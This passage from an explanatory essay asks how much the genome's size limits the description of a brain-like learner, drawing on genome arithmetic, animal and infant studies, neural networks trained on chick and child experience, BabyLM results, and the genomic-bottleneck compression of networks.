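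Nobody has measured how much information the decoder holds, so the genome's 775 megabytes are not a proven limit on the description length of a newborn's brain. That limit would be much too low only if the egg and the womb carried a large amount of specific information about how to wire a brain, and none of the evidence above shows that they do. Noble would not accept that the genome is the main place to look for such information, because he sees no reason why cells should have stopped evolving once genomes arose.

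#### Translating chemistry into code

Even a complete recipe in DNA might be longer when written as a computer program. The added length is at most that of a program that simulates the decoder, meaning the egg and its surroundings, and the laws of physics that govern the decoder probably have a short description. Description length doesn't include running time, though, and an atom-by-atom simulation would take far too long to run. A program fast enough to be useful may have to replace the chemistry with shortcuts, and nobody knows how much code those would need. They could also make the program shorter, because much of what a cell does has nothing to do with thinking.

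### A newborn learner and an adult mind

The genome bound applies to the brain before it has learned anything. The brain can easily take in more information later, from the senses and from other people, than the genome supplied.

A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 4.2 × 10^8 seconds by the age of 20. If the brain retained 15 bits per second from experience over that time, the total would equal the genome's full capacity of 6.2 × 10^9 bits. Matching the protected part of the genome would take a little over one bit per second. These rates are break-even points, not measurements, but the senses deliver far more than either, so the brain would have to keep only a small fraction of what they deliver.

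Culture adds more information. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes as plain text, so about 1,300 books take up as much space as a genome, although readers don't remember them word for word.

Myers's comparison with the processor works for learned knowledge. He says that a perfect copy of a processor would not come with the game *Halo*. In the same way, a perfect copy of a newborn's brain would not speak English or know any physics. That may be acceptable for Kurzweil's purpose, because the copy could learn as a child does. But its builders would still need to provide years of suitable experience, which a genome-sized program doesn't include.

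In language models, too, the learner's program is much smaller than what it learns. Willison (2025) describes nanochat, a small chat model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released for teaching. Its code has about 8,000 lines, or roughly 330 kilobytes. Training produces about 561 million weights, which take up 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 3,000 times the size of the code. By default, the model trains on about 24 gigabytes of text, which is about 70,000 times the size of the code.

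The weights nevertheless have a short description for anyone who already has the training text: the code and the random numbers used in training. Someone without the text would need a far longer description. A genome is comparable to the code, so its size is not a sound estimate for the weights.

Nanochat also depends on a decoder. Its 8,000 lines use PyTorch, a large library for training networks, and need an operating system and a processor to run. Counting all of this would make the recipe much longer. But PyTorch serves many kinds of networks and contains nothing specific to conversation. Noble disagrees with Kurzweil's defenders about whether an egg cell likewise contains nothing specific to brains.

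According to Willison, four hours of training on rented hardware, at a cost of about $100, produces a model that can hold a conversation, and 12 hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2. Both are far from human-level learners. The example shows that a short program can produce a large and partly capable network, but it doesn't show how long the program for a human-level one would be.

### Does the chimpanzee genome lower the bound?

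Some people argue that the bound should be much lower because humans and chimpanzees share about 98.8% of their DNA. They reason that chimpanzees lack human intelligence, so the instructions for it must be in the remaining 1.2%.

We can estimate how much information those differences hold. Across 3.1 billion positions, 1.2% comes to about 37 million changed letters. If they are scattered at random, recording their positions takes about 36 megabytes and recording the new letters takes another 7, for a total of about 44 megabytes. Most of the differences probably have no effect, so the relevant part should be smaller.

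The list of genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees is short, but it describes a human only together with the chimpanzee genome. The DNA that the two species share builds the eyes, memory and cortex with which a human child learns. Similarly, a software update can be small because the user already has the program. A description of human intelligence that starts from nothing has to include the shared DNA.

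The comparison between human and chimpanzee DNA does suggest that a machine with all the abilities of a chimpanzee might need only small additions to reach human level. This is uncertain, because the machine could match a chimpanzee's behaviour while working very differently inside, in which case the list of DNA changes would not apply to it.

Leaving out DNA that serves only the liver or the immune system is more reasonable, since an artificial learner needs neither. How much DNA this excludes is hard to calculate, because genes like RHEB act on growth in general and also play a role in the brain.

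### Short programs can be hard to find

Even if the genome bound is correct and a program of 25 million bytes is enough, an engineer still has to find that program, and we can't tell from its length how hard that is.

Evolution itself could not have found the human genome by guessing. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, report a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each of them had been an independent random guess, evolution could have expected to hit a target that takes

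log2(10^30) ≈ 100 bits

to specify, or about 133 bits for 10^40 creatures. That is 50 to 66 letters of DNA. The exact amino acid sequence of RHEB alone takes 184 × log2(20), or about 795 bits.

Blind guessing succeeds only if at least about one in 10^40 random genomes would work, though the guess needn't match any particular genome exactly. Nobody knows what share would produce intelligence, but a working brain depends on thousands of proteins, so it is hard to see how the share could be that large. Shulman and Bostrom add that Baum considers only one planet. But other planets would help little, since even 10^27 planets like Earth would add only 90 bits.

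Baum concludes that evolution must have kept partial successes and built on them, because it could not have relied on brute force. For example, guessing 60 letters all at once takes about 4^60, or 10^36, attempts. But if each correct letter brings its own advantage, selection can keep it while trying the next, and 60 letters take at most 240 attempts.

Real genomes fall between these extremes, because the effect of one letter often depends on others. A path of small improvements exists only if most of the steps are useful or at least harmless. The description length of the finished genome doesn't show whether there was such a path or how many steps it had.

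Engineers also need either partial successes to build on or an understanding of what they are looking for, because trying every program of just 20 bytes would take more than 10^48 attempts. Nanochat is only 8,000 lines long, but it relies on decades of research into which networks and training methods work. The code contains the results of that research but not the failed attempts.

#### Compact designs that people would not invent

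A short design can be harder to invent than a long one. The genome of *E. coli* would fit on a floppy disk, yet no engineer has made a machine that can find food, repair itself and build complete copies of itself as the bacterium does.

Colonies of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* use a single process, growth, to sense oxygen, steer and move towards it. An engineer might give a small robot oxygen sensors on each side and a propeller to do the same task. The bacteria grow into long, tangled filaments that twist as they lengthen. The tangle holds the filaments' ends in place, so the twist bends them into loops that push outwards from the colony. Loops with more oxygen grow faster, so the colony extends in that direction without comparing oxygen levels at different places.

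Designs like this take little DNA because each part does several jobs, which also makes them hard to plan or take apart. Engineers usually prefer separate parts that they can test one at a time, which makes their designs longer. The shortest program for intelligence might therefore be of a kind that people would never think of, and the first one they build might be much longer.

File sizes exaggerate the difference between evolution and engineers, because programmers rarely have a reason to save space. When they do, they can save a lot. The shooting game *.kkrieger* has several kinds of weapons and enemies, detailed textures and a soundtrack, yet it takes up less than 100 kilobytes because it generates most of its content from rules. But its programmers already knew how to write a shooting game, while nobody has a working design for a human-level learner that could be shortened in the same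 way.

### How far the bound reaches

The genome bound is strongest against the claim Kurzweil wanted to answer. At 25 bytes per line, a trillion lines of code take up 25 terabytes, about 32,000 times the capacity of the genome. If a newborn's brain needed that much information, nearly all of it would have to come from the egg and the womb, and there is no evidence that either supplies so much wiring information. A forecaster can therefore give little weight to the idea that a human-level learner needs trillions of lines, though a program fast enough to use may be longer than the shortest one.

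The bound doesn't support Kurzweil's dates. A million lines of code could take ten years or a thousand to write, depending on how well people understand what the code has to do. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much neuroscientists already knew or how quickly they were learning, and genome size doesn't provide one.

A small genome also doesn't show that intelligence rests on a few simple principles. Genome size sets only an upper limit on the length of the description, and that limit is large when measured in code. The full genome has room for about 31 million lines, and even the 63 megabytes under selection have room for 2.5 million, about 300 times as many as nanochat. That is enough for many special mechanisms as well as for one general learning rule.

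In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Adam Marblestone suggests that some of this space in the genome might encode the measures of error that the brain learns from. Language models learn from one simple measure, how badly they predict the next piece of text. Marblestone thinks evolution may have given different brain areas many such measures, which turn on at different stages of development. He likens this to "a lot of Python code". Such a brain could learn almost everything it knows and still depend on a long inborn program that determines what it learns and when.

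## What are animals born with, and can machines learn the same things without it?

The size of a genome doesn't show how much an animal has to learn, so biologists and psychologists look for skills that appear before the animal could have learned them. Computer scientists have also trained neural networks on the experience of a young animal or a child to test whether they learn the same skills.

### Behaviour that animals don't have to learn

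Zador argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour. He starts from the number of labelled examples that neural networks need. One system for answering questions about pictures learned from more than 10^7 question-answer pairs. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a child would need an answer every three seconds, day and night, to get that many in a year.

Many computer scientists reply that children learn mostly without labels, by finding regularities in what they see and hear. Zador agrees that this may play a role, but points out that most animals have far less time to learn than a child. A squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt.

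How soon after birth an animal can do something is weak evidence that the ability is innate, because some preparation happens in the womb, as with calves, and the animal may learn fast. Zador's better examples are animals that lacked the relevant experience. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents. The difference therefore doesn't come from the mother's example, though each mouse may still need some practice at digging.

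He also gives an evolutionary reason to expect inborn skills. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to reach the same adult level. The first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage only if it raises the adult level above what inborn behaviour could reach, for example because the environment changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

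Zador therefore expects most skills to combine inborn circuits with learning, with the circuits serving as "scaffolding". Rats have neurons that each fire only when the animal is in a particular place, and together these neurons form a map. Young rats form this map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is inborn, but each map's content is learned. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but still have to learn to tell individuals apart.

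These cases show that some quite specific behaviour is inborn, but not that most behaviour is, because nobody has a good way to count behaviours or to measure how much of a skill such as hunting is inborn.

### Core knowledge in infants

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke makes a similar case for humans. She proposes that infants start life with a few separate systems, which she calls "core knowledge", for understanding things like objects, places, numbers and other people. Infants can't say what they know, so psychologists measure how long they look at events, because they tend to look longer at ones they don't expect.

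In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the hidden box than when it stopped at the box. The psychologists concluded that the infants knew the box was still there.

Two years earlier, Philip Kellman and Spelke had shown four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block that hid its middle. Afterwards, the infants looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had seen a single object and the two pieces surprised them. They didn't do this if the rod had stayed still, so they apparently used a rule that parts moving together belong to one object.

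But four or five months is a long time to learn. A five-month-old who is awake ten hours a day has been looking at the world for about 1,500 hours. When Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the rod test with newborns in 1990, the newborns reacted as though they had seen two separate pieces. The rule could still be inborn and mature later, as walking partly does, but the looking experiments can't distinguish that from learning.

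### Can the same cortex do different jobs?

Surgery on newborn ferrets gives some support to the view that much of the brain learns its function. Mriganka Sur's laboratory redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound signals to the auditory cortex, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eye as the animals grew up. Many of its neurons came to respond to lines at particular angles. Neurons that responded to similar angles lay close together, as they do in visual cortex, though the arrangement was less orderly.

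In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could see with this tissue. They rewired one side of each ferret's brain, then trained the animals to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. During training, they showed the light only to the normal side. When they later showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets mostly went to the light spout.

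A patch of cortex can therefore take on a different function if it receives different input. The rewired tissue was not a blank slate, though, because it still had the layers, cell types and learning rules of auditory cortex, and these may have allowed it to handle images. The less orderly map also suggests that visual cortex has some features of its own.

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit, and that areas differ mainly in what they connect to. He had found in the 1950s that neurons stacked above one another in a cat's cortex respond to similar kinds of touch, and he took these columns to be the repeating unit. Zador thinks such a circuit may exist, with minor variations. He notes that the wiring of visual and auditory cortex is quite similar, although each has its peculiarities.

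Other neuroscientists doubt that the columns are important. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in 2005 that nobody had found a function for them. Squirrel monkeys, for example, vary widely in whether they have one well-known type of column, with no obvious effect on their sight. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean suggested in 2014 that the cortex contains a varied set of basic operations, which different areas combine in different ways.

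Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, other parts of the brain could still produce a lot of inborn behaviour. Spiders, for example, hunt without a cortex.

### What a trained network can show

Inborn knowledge is hard to distinguish from fast learning in experiments on animals. The distinction is easier to draw in networks, because their designers know what they built in. If a network with a weak built-in prior learns a skill from the same experience as an animal, that experience must contain enough information to learn the skill, so the animal didn't have to be born with it. The animal may have been born with it anyway, since Zador's comparison of the two species suggests why evolution would build in things that an animal could have learned.

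A network's failure is harder to interpret. The network may lack some structure that the animal inherits, or it may have a poor learning rule. It may have been trained on a recording, while the animal chose where to look. The network's test may also require something that the animal's test did not.

### Chicks that have seen only one object

Chicks can look after themselves from the day they hatch, so researchers can control everything they see. In an experiment by Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and each lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object, meaning they become attached to it and try to stay near it.

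In the second week, the screens showed the familiar object on one side and an unfamiliar one on the other, from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks recognized their object from all 12, even when the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a bare world contains enough to learn from. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around in it and recorded 10,000 images from its point of view. They used these images to train convolutional networks by five methods that need no labels. They then froze each network, trained a simple classifier on top of it to distinguish the two objects in images from 11 of the viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. The five methods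 scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of that score came from the architecture. A 34-layer convolutional network reached 76.1% with random weights and only the classifier on top trained. The best method of training the network itself raised this by 4.2 percentage points, to 80.3%. A 10-layer network started lower, at 60.1%, but reached 88.9% by the same method, so the architecture that scored higher before training did not score higher after it.

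Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, had already tried the task with far less built-in structure. They used vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and learn from the data how the squares relate. The learning rule, which was equally general, made the network represent images more similarly if they appeared within 300 milliseconds of each other, because successive views usually show the same thing. All but the smallest transformers did at least as well as the chicks. A convolutional network trained in a similar way beat the transformers by 7.3 percentage points, so built-in assumptions about space helped but weren't necessary.

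The networks also learned without much more experience than the chicks had. The virtual chick recorded ten images a second, so the 80,000 images used for the transformers cover a little over two hours. Each network went through them 100 times, for eight million presentations in all. Pandey, Wood and Wood estimate that a newborn animal that sleeps half the time takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, which would come to three million in a week. By this rough count, the networks were trained on fewer different images than a chick sees in a week, but on more images in total when repeats are included.

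The classifier weakens the comparison because it learned from labelled pictures of both objects from many angles, while chicks get no labels. But the transformers still did as well as the chicks when the classifier saw only one viewpoint range, and a version with no labels beat chance. The experiments show that a chick doesn't need inborn knowledge of objects to recognize one from a new angle, but not how a network would come to act on that recognition.

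Chicks' abilities also have limits that suggest learning. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, each chick grew up with one virtual object, shown either with ordinary surfaces or as a line drawing. The chicks recognized objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. If they had been born with a general ability to recognize shapes by their outlines, they should have recognized the drawings too.

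### Telling an object from its background

Networks did much worse when they had to control a virtual chick themselves. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) based its task on an experiment in which chicks spent five days with one object rotating in front of one background. The object and background always appeared together, so a learner that only tracks which things appear together would have no basis for separating them. The chicks still recognized the object on new backgrounds and from new angles.

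The virtual chicks chose their own movements. Real chicks imprint without any training, but Garimella and colleagues had to motivate the virtual chicks with a reward that grew as the object filled more of their view. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The simplest networks learned to find and approach the familiar object, but they did no better than chance when both objects appeared on the familiar background or both on a new one. None of the more elaborate networks solved the task.

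The reward is a more likely cause of this failure than passive input. During training, a network that approached the background would have earned about as much as one that approached the object, so the reward did little to train the network to tell them apart. Passive input can't explain the failure, because the virtual chicks moved around by themselves.

Real chicks may tend to group things that move together, as four-month-olds did with the rod. This would let them separate the object from the background, because the object turned while the background stayed still. Pandey and colleagues (2024) note that chicks learn to make this separation only if objects move slowly and smoothly. The experiment can't show whether chicks are born with the tendency or quickly acquire it through a learning rule.

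### Learning before birth

A structure that exists at birth may be a product of training. Before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, and help shape its visual system. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) generated up to 160,000 simulated images of chick retinal waves. They trained vision transformers on these images with the same rule, which makes a model's representations of successive images more alike.

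The trained networks developed three features of newborn visual systems that untrained ones lacked. Their early layers became sensitive to the angles of edges. Later layers grouped objects by shape, whereas untrained networks grouped them by colour. Units in deeper layers responded to larger parts of the image.

Pandey, Wood and Wood treat this as evidence that experience rather than genetic instruction organizes the visual system. But in an animal, genes build the retina that makes the waves. The waves are a kind of training data that the animal produces for itself, and natural selection can change their content. The instructions for producing them could take up little room in the genome.

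Zador's argument is still partly right. The genome would still be responsible for an ability ready at birth, but it could supply a learning rule and some practice material instead of finished wiring. A designer could then copy the result by adding a short stage of training.

### Words and pictures from a child's camera

Researchers can't raise a human infant in a chamber with one object, so they record what children see at home. The SAYCam project put head-mounted cameras on three children for about two hours a week. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports 194 hours of recordings from one child, known as S, between the ages of 6 and 30 months. If a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, the recordings cover about one in 40 of S's waking hours during that period.

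In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained vision networks on these recordings and argued that networks can learn high-level visual categories from a child's perspective without strong built-in priors. The same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues added speech, using 60 hours of S's recordings. Their network learned to give a picture and an utterance similar internal codes if they had occurred together and different codes if they had not. It could then match words to pictures, including photographs of objects that S had never seen.

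Vong and Lake, in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), repeated the work with all three children and seven times as much training data, which automatic transcription made possible. The network learned words from each child's recordings, but its performance varied between children.

Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that the success of such networks is weak evidence about how children learn, because the networks go through shuffled recordings many times, while a child lives through events once and in order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a network can still learn which words go with which objects when it receives the recordings once and in order.

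#### Where the eyes come from

The largest test of this kind also shows what the word-learning networks had been missing. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children in BabyView, a newer collection. They paired each utterance with the video frame at its midpoint, producing 1.69 million pairs. The network was tested on 60 common objects. It had to pick the photograph of a given object from a set of four, so guessing would score 25%.

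Frank and colleagues separated learning to see from learning words by first training a vision network, then freezing it and training only the connection between pictures and words. With a vision network trained on about 1.7 billion selected images from the internet, the system scored 81.6%. With vision networks trained on the children's own video, the system scored above chance but far lower at every amount of data.

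The children's video supplied 9.7 million images, about 1/175 as many as the internet collection. The test photographs also looked more like internet images than like a toddler's view, so Frank and colleagues ran another test with pictures from BabyView itself, and the internet-trained networks did better on that one too.

A general rule for linking words to things that occur together is therefore enough to learn many common nouns, if the learner already sees well. The experiment doesn't show where good vision should come from, and Frank and colleagues mention both learning and inheritance as possibilities. The internet images can stand in for either, but they aren't part of a child's experience.

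Most of what the children heard was of little use for this kind of learning. By an automatic rating, only about 10% of utterances referred to something visible in the picture, though comparison with human ratings suggests the true share is about 16%. Training on only the 172,000 pairs the rating picked out gave 88.8%, better than training on everything. Toddlers are very sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, so they may be able to pick out the useful moments themselves, an ability that was not built into the networks.

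The networks also learned on a different schedule from children. At one year, children know few of the 60 words, although they have been awake for longer than the total length of the recordings. During the second year, they improve much faster than the networks do when given more data. Children's memory, attention and social understanding are also developing during this time, so a machine with a fixed design may be a poor model of a child even if it ends up knowing the same words.

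#### A better way to learn from the same video

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the child-trained vision networks scored low because a child's view of the world contains too little information. The study used 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking life, and a different learning task. Its network receives one full frame of video and only a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second away, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the few visible patches of the second mainly show how things have moved.

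Researchers can then get information from the trained network by changing its input slightly. To find the outline of an object, they shift one small patch of it and see which other parts of the picture the network moves with it. Those parts belong to the same object. This requires no labels, but Aw and colleagues had to write the procedure.

The network correctly picked the farther of two points in a scene more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand pushes it or takes away its support. Training on only 132 hours of video from a single child gave similar results on most tasks, even when the network went through the video just once, in order of the child's age.

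V-JEPA2, another video network, did about as well on the physics test after training on internet video, but not after training on BabyView. If Aw and colleagues had tried only that network, they might have mistaken its weakness for a problem with the child's video. Performance also depended on how they hid the frames, and was much worse when they hid equal shares of both.

Aw and colleagues conclude that children may inherit a small scaffold of an architecture, a learning rule and some procedures for reading out the answers, and learn the rest. They see this as evidence against strong versions of nativism, the view that much knowledge is inborn, because the network has no built-in concept of an object. But its outlining procedure relies on the principle that an object's parts move together, which is close to what Kellman and Spelke found in infants. One could reasonably call that procedure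 inborn knowledge about objects.

The physics test was also fairly lenient. It gave the network the hand's final position and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the true result than the starting picture was. It didn't test whether the network knows that hidden objects still exist, which takes memory over many frames. The result is therefore evidence that some of the abilities Spelke describes can be learned, but it doesn't address the one tested in the drawbridge experiment.

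### Grammar from a hundred million words

Linguists have long argued over whether children could learn grammar from what they hear alone. According to the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, this input is too limited to determine the rules, so part of grammar must be inborn. Large language models learn grammar without any built-in rules, but they are trained on far more words than a child hears.

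The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that started in 2023, removes most of this advantage by having entrants train language models on an amount of language that a child could plausibly encounter. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes an engineering aim, to develop training methods that need less data, and a scientific aim, to build models similar enough to people that we can learn about people by experimenting on the models. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million words for one main category and 100 million for another, and adds a category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

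Frank and colleagues' recordings can be used to estimate how long a child would take to hear as many words as these limits allow. The recordings contain 697 utterances an hour, or 2.8 million over a year of 4,000 waking hours. At four words per utterance, a child would hear about 11 million words a year and reach the limits in roughly one and nine years. The real times are probably longer, because parents tend to record when people are talking. As plain text, 100 million words take up about 600 megabytes, a fortieth of nanochat's default training text.

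*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores under the 2026 rules for 100 million words. Its best model learns to split words into pieces as it trains, whereas most language models split them in a fixed way. The table compares this model with one that has GPT-2's architecture and was trained on the same text. All scores are percentages.

| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | GPT-2 architecture | Best model |
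|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical one of two similar sentences | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| COMPS | Know which properties belong to which things | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| EWoK | Apply basic knowledge of the physical and social world | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Entity tracking | Follow how things change in the course of a text | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

Both models scored well above chance on grammar, though neither started with any rules of grammar. A general learner can therefore acquire a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. This weakens the poverty of the stimulus argument for the kinds of sentences that BLiMP covers, but doesn't refute it. The models still get more than a fifth of cases wrong, and children speak in sentences long before they have heard 100 million words.

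The other scores are close to chance, but this is poor evidence that knowledge of the world has to be inborn. Children learn about objects by seeing and handling them, while these models learn only from text. The tests may also be unreliable. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK and entity tracking as secondary because their results appear noisier.

The competition also gives its entrants some advantages over a child. They may go through the text ten times, so a model in the larger category can process a billion words, and there is no limit on computing power. Much of the competition is about finding better ways to use a fixed amount of text. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category learned by guessing hidden words, and changed which words were hidden as training went on. In Song, Qian and colleagues' *The First ChineseBabyLM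 Challenge* (2026), the overall winner also had to predict the pinyin, a spelling of Chinese in Latin letters that shows how each word sounds. This extra task supplied information that a child gets by listening but that the text lacks.

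## Does building evolved structure into machines help them?

Designers may help a network learn faster by building in part of what it could otherwise learn from data. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to do this. Some want machines to start with more of the structure that evolution gave to animals, while others prefer general methods that improve as computing power gets cheaper.

### Innate structure and the bitter lesson

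In 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten kinds of machinery that he thinks a learner should start with. They include ways to represent objects, places and paths, cause and effect, and the difference between a category and one of its members. Most of these are ways of organizing knowledge rather than facts about the world. Zador's advice is closer to biology. He wants designers to study the wiring rules that have evolved.

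In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) draws the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argues that researchers design systems as if computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve them. But computing power keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. Systems with built-in knowledge improve at first and then level off, and simpler methods that can use the extra computing power overtake them.

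Sutton's examples include chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. He concludes that designers should build in only search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He advises against building in simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, which are nearly the same things Marcus wants to include.

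Both sides accept some built-in structure. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", and the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in 2019 that people had designed these too. The history also supports Sutton better in some fields than in others. Chess programs can generate practice games as fast as their computers allow, but a robot that learns in the real world has to practice in real time.

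### Why stop at what the genome contains?

If designers should leave out everything that a machine can learn, they could also leave out the brain's inborn structure and let a search discover it, as evolution did. The programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, considers this objection after years of work on self-driving cars. He argues that a driving system shouldn't contain code about traffic cones, because human DNA contains nothing about them and people learn about them from experience. He then asks why hard-coding what DNA does contain should be any better.

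Hotz argues that engineers already have a working example in the brain. He compares the problem to building a radio. Someone could recreate the conditions that produced the radio's inventor, but it would be much easier to take a radio apart, copy each piece and test the copies in the original. Hotz regards the brain as a collection of "hacks" that engineers can replicate, and would accept software with a separate directory for each major part, such as the neocortex and the hippocampus.

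The analogy is weaker for brains because nobody can yet remove one part, replace it with a copy and check that the brain still works. The genome also reflects needs that a machine may not have, such as surviving the first weeks of life. A machine can train for months before anyone relies on it.

Hotz allows hand-written code beyond what is in DNA if the task is simple enough. He writes that a system that drives trains should have a file for train signals. So his rule is that engineers should copy or code whatever they understand well and have the system learn the rest. They can take ideas from the genome about what to try, but they don't need to limit every design to what it contains.

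### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues' compression algorithm copies the limit on the genome's size and leaves the choice of structure to training. A small network, representing the genome, generates the weights of a large network, representing the brain.

In their simplest test, the large network had to recognize handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, 800 units in the middle and ten outputs, with 636,010 weights and other adjustable numbers in all. The algorithm works as follows:

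1. Every unit in the large network gets a label of ten binary digits. For a pixel, the label gives its position in the image.
2. The small network receives the labels of two units, 20 digits in total, and outputs one number, the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair fills in the large network.
3. The large network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task.
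4. The small network trains to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels. It is too small to memorize them, so it has to find patterns.
5. The weights that the small network generates replace those of the large network, which then trains again. Shuvaev and colleagues repeated the cycle 500 times.

At the end, they discard the large network, generate a new one from the small network alone and test it before it has any training of its own. The labels imitate the molecular markers on real neurons. The aim is to minimize

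J = E0 + λH

where E0 is the large network's error before training, H is the size of the small network and λ sets how much size matters. In practice, they chose a size for the small network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

The table gives results for two image collections. The second, CIFAR-10, contains colour photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats and airplanes. The large network used for it was convolutional, with about 1.4 million weights. Random guessing would score 10% on either collection.

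| Task | Numbers in the small network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The inborn ability to read digits with 94% accuracy fits into about 8 kilobytes, at four bytes per number. In the video game *BeamRider*, a network kept nearly all its performance after about 3,500-fold compression. These results show that quite specific skills can pass through a narrow bottleneck.

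The brain would need far more compression, since a full list of its connections takes about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. For 10^11 neurons, each label would need 37 binary digits, so the network would need only 74 inputs to take the labels of two neurons. But this is the minimum for telling the neurons apart, and it doesn't show that such a small network could generate a brain that does anything useful.

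#### Transfer to new tasks

On CIFAR-10, a compressed network started at a higher level of performance, then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level by training. It would be more useful to a designer if it also learned new things faster.

Compression had mixed results on new tasks. A network compressed on digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits. Compression worked better when the network moved from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. A network generated from the compressed description, which had 92 times fewer numbers than the original weights, learned the new task in about one pass through the data. So did a network that started with all the original weights, while one that started from random weights needed about 20 passes.

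When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% correct after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the original. Transferring only the last two layers worked worse than starting from random weights. The early layers seem to hold general features of images, while the last ones are specific to the old task. A designer who wants to reuse inborn structure therefore has to know which part is general.

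Compression also changed how HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, moved. With ordinary training, it often learned odd solutions, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With networks generated from a compressed description, it ran normally. When gravity increased by 50%, these networks performed poorly at first but recovered much faster than networks that kept their full trained weights. Compression in this test was only 4.9-fold, so even a mild limit on complexity can discourage solutions that work in just one setting.

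#### What the compression costs

The small network gets its knowledge from training on the same task, so the algorithm doesn't remove the need for data. In the digit test, each of the 500 cycles used 10,000 images, for five million image presentations. Ordinary training took about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million presentations. The extra training is worthwhile only if many networks use the result, as every newborn of a species uses its genome.

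Engineers can also copy a trained network's weights exactly, with almost no effort, so they don't need a bottleneck to pass them on and would use one only because it encourages simpler solutions. Shuvaev and colleagues did not try to compete with the best methods on these tasks. Their algorithm also differs from evolution in that the weights learned in one cycle directly change the genome for the next, whereas animals don't write what they learn into their DNA.

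*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version in which the genome network specifies a probability distribution for each weight, and development draws a value from it. This is more like biology, where the same genes produce slightly different brains.

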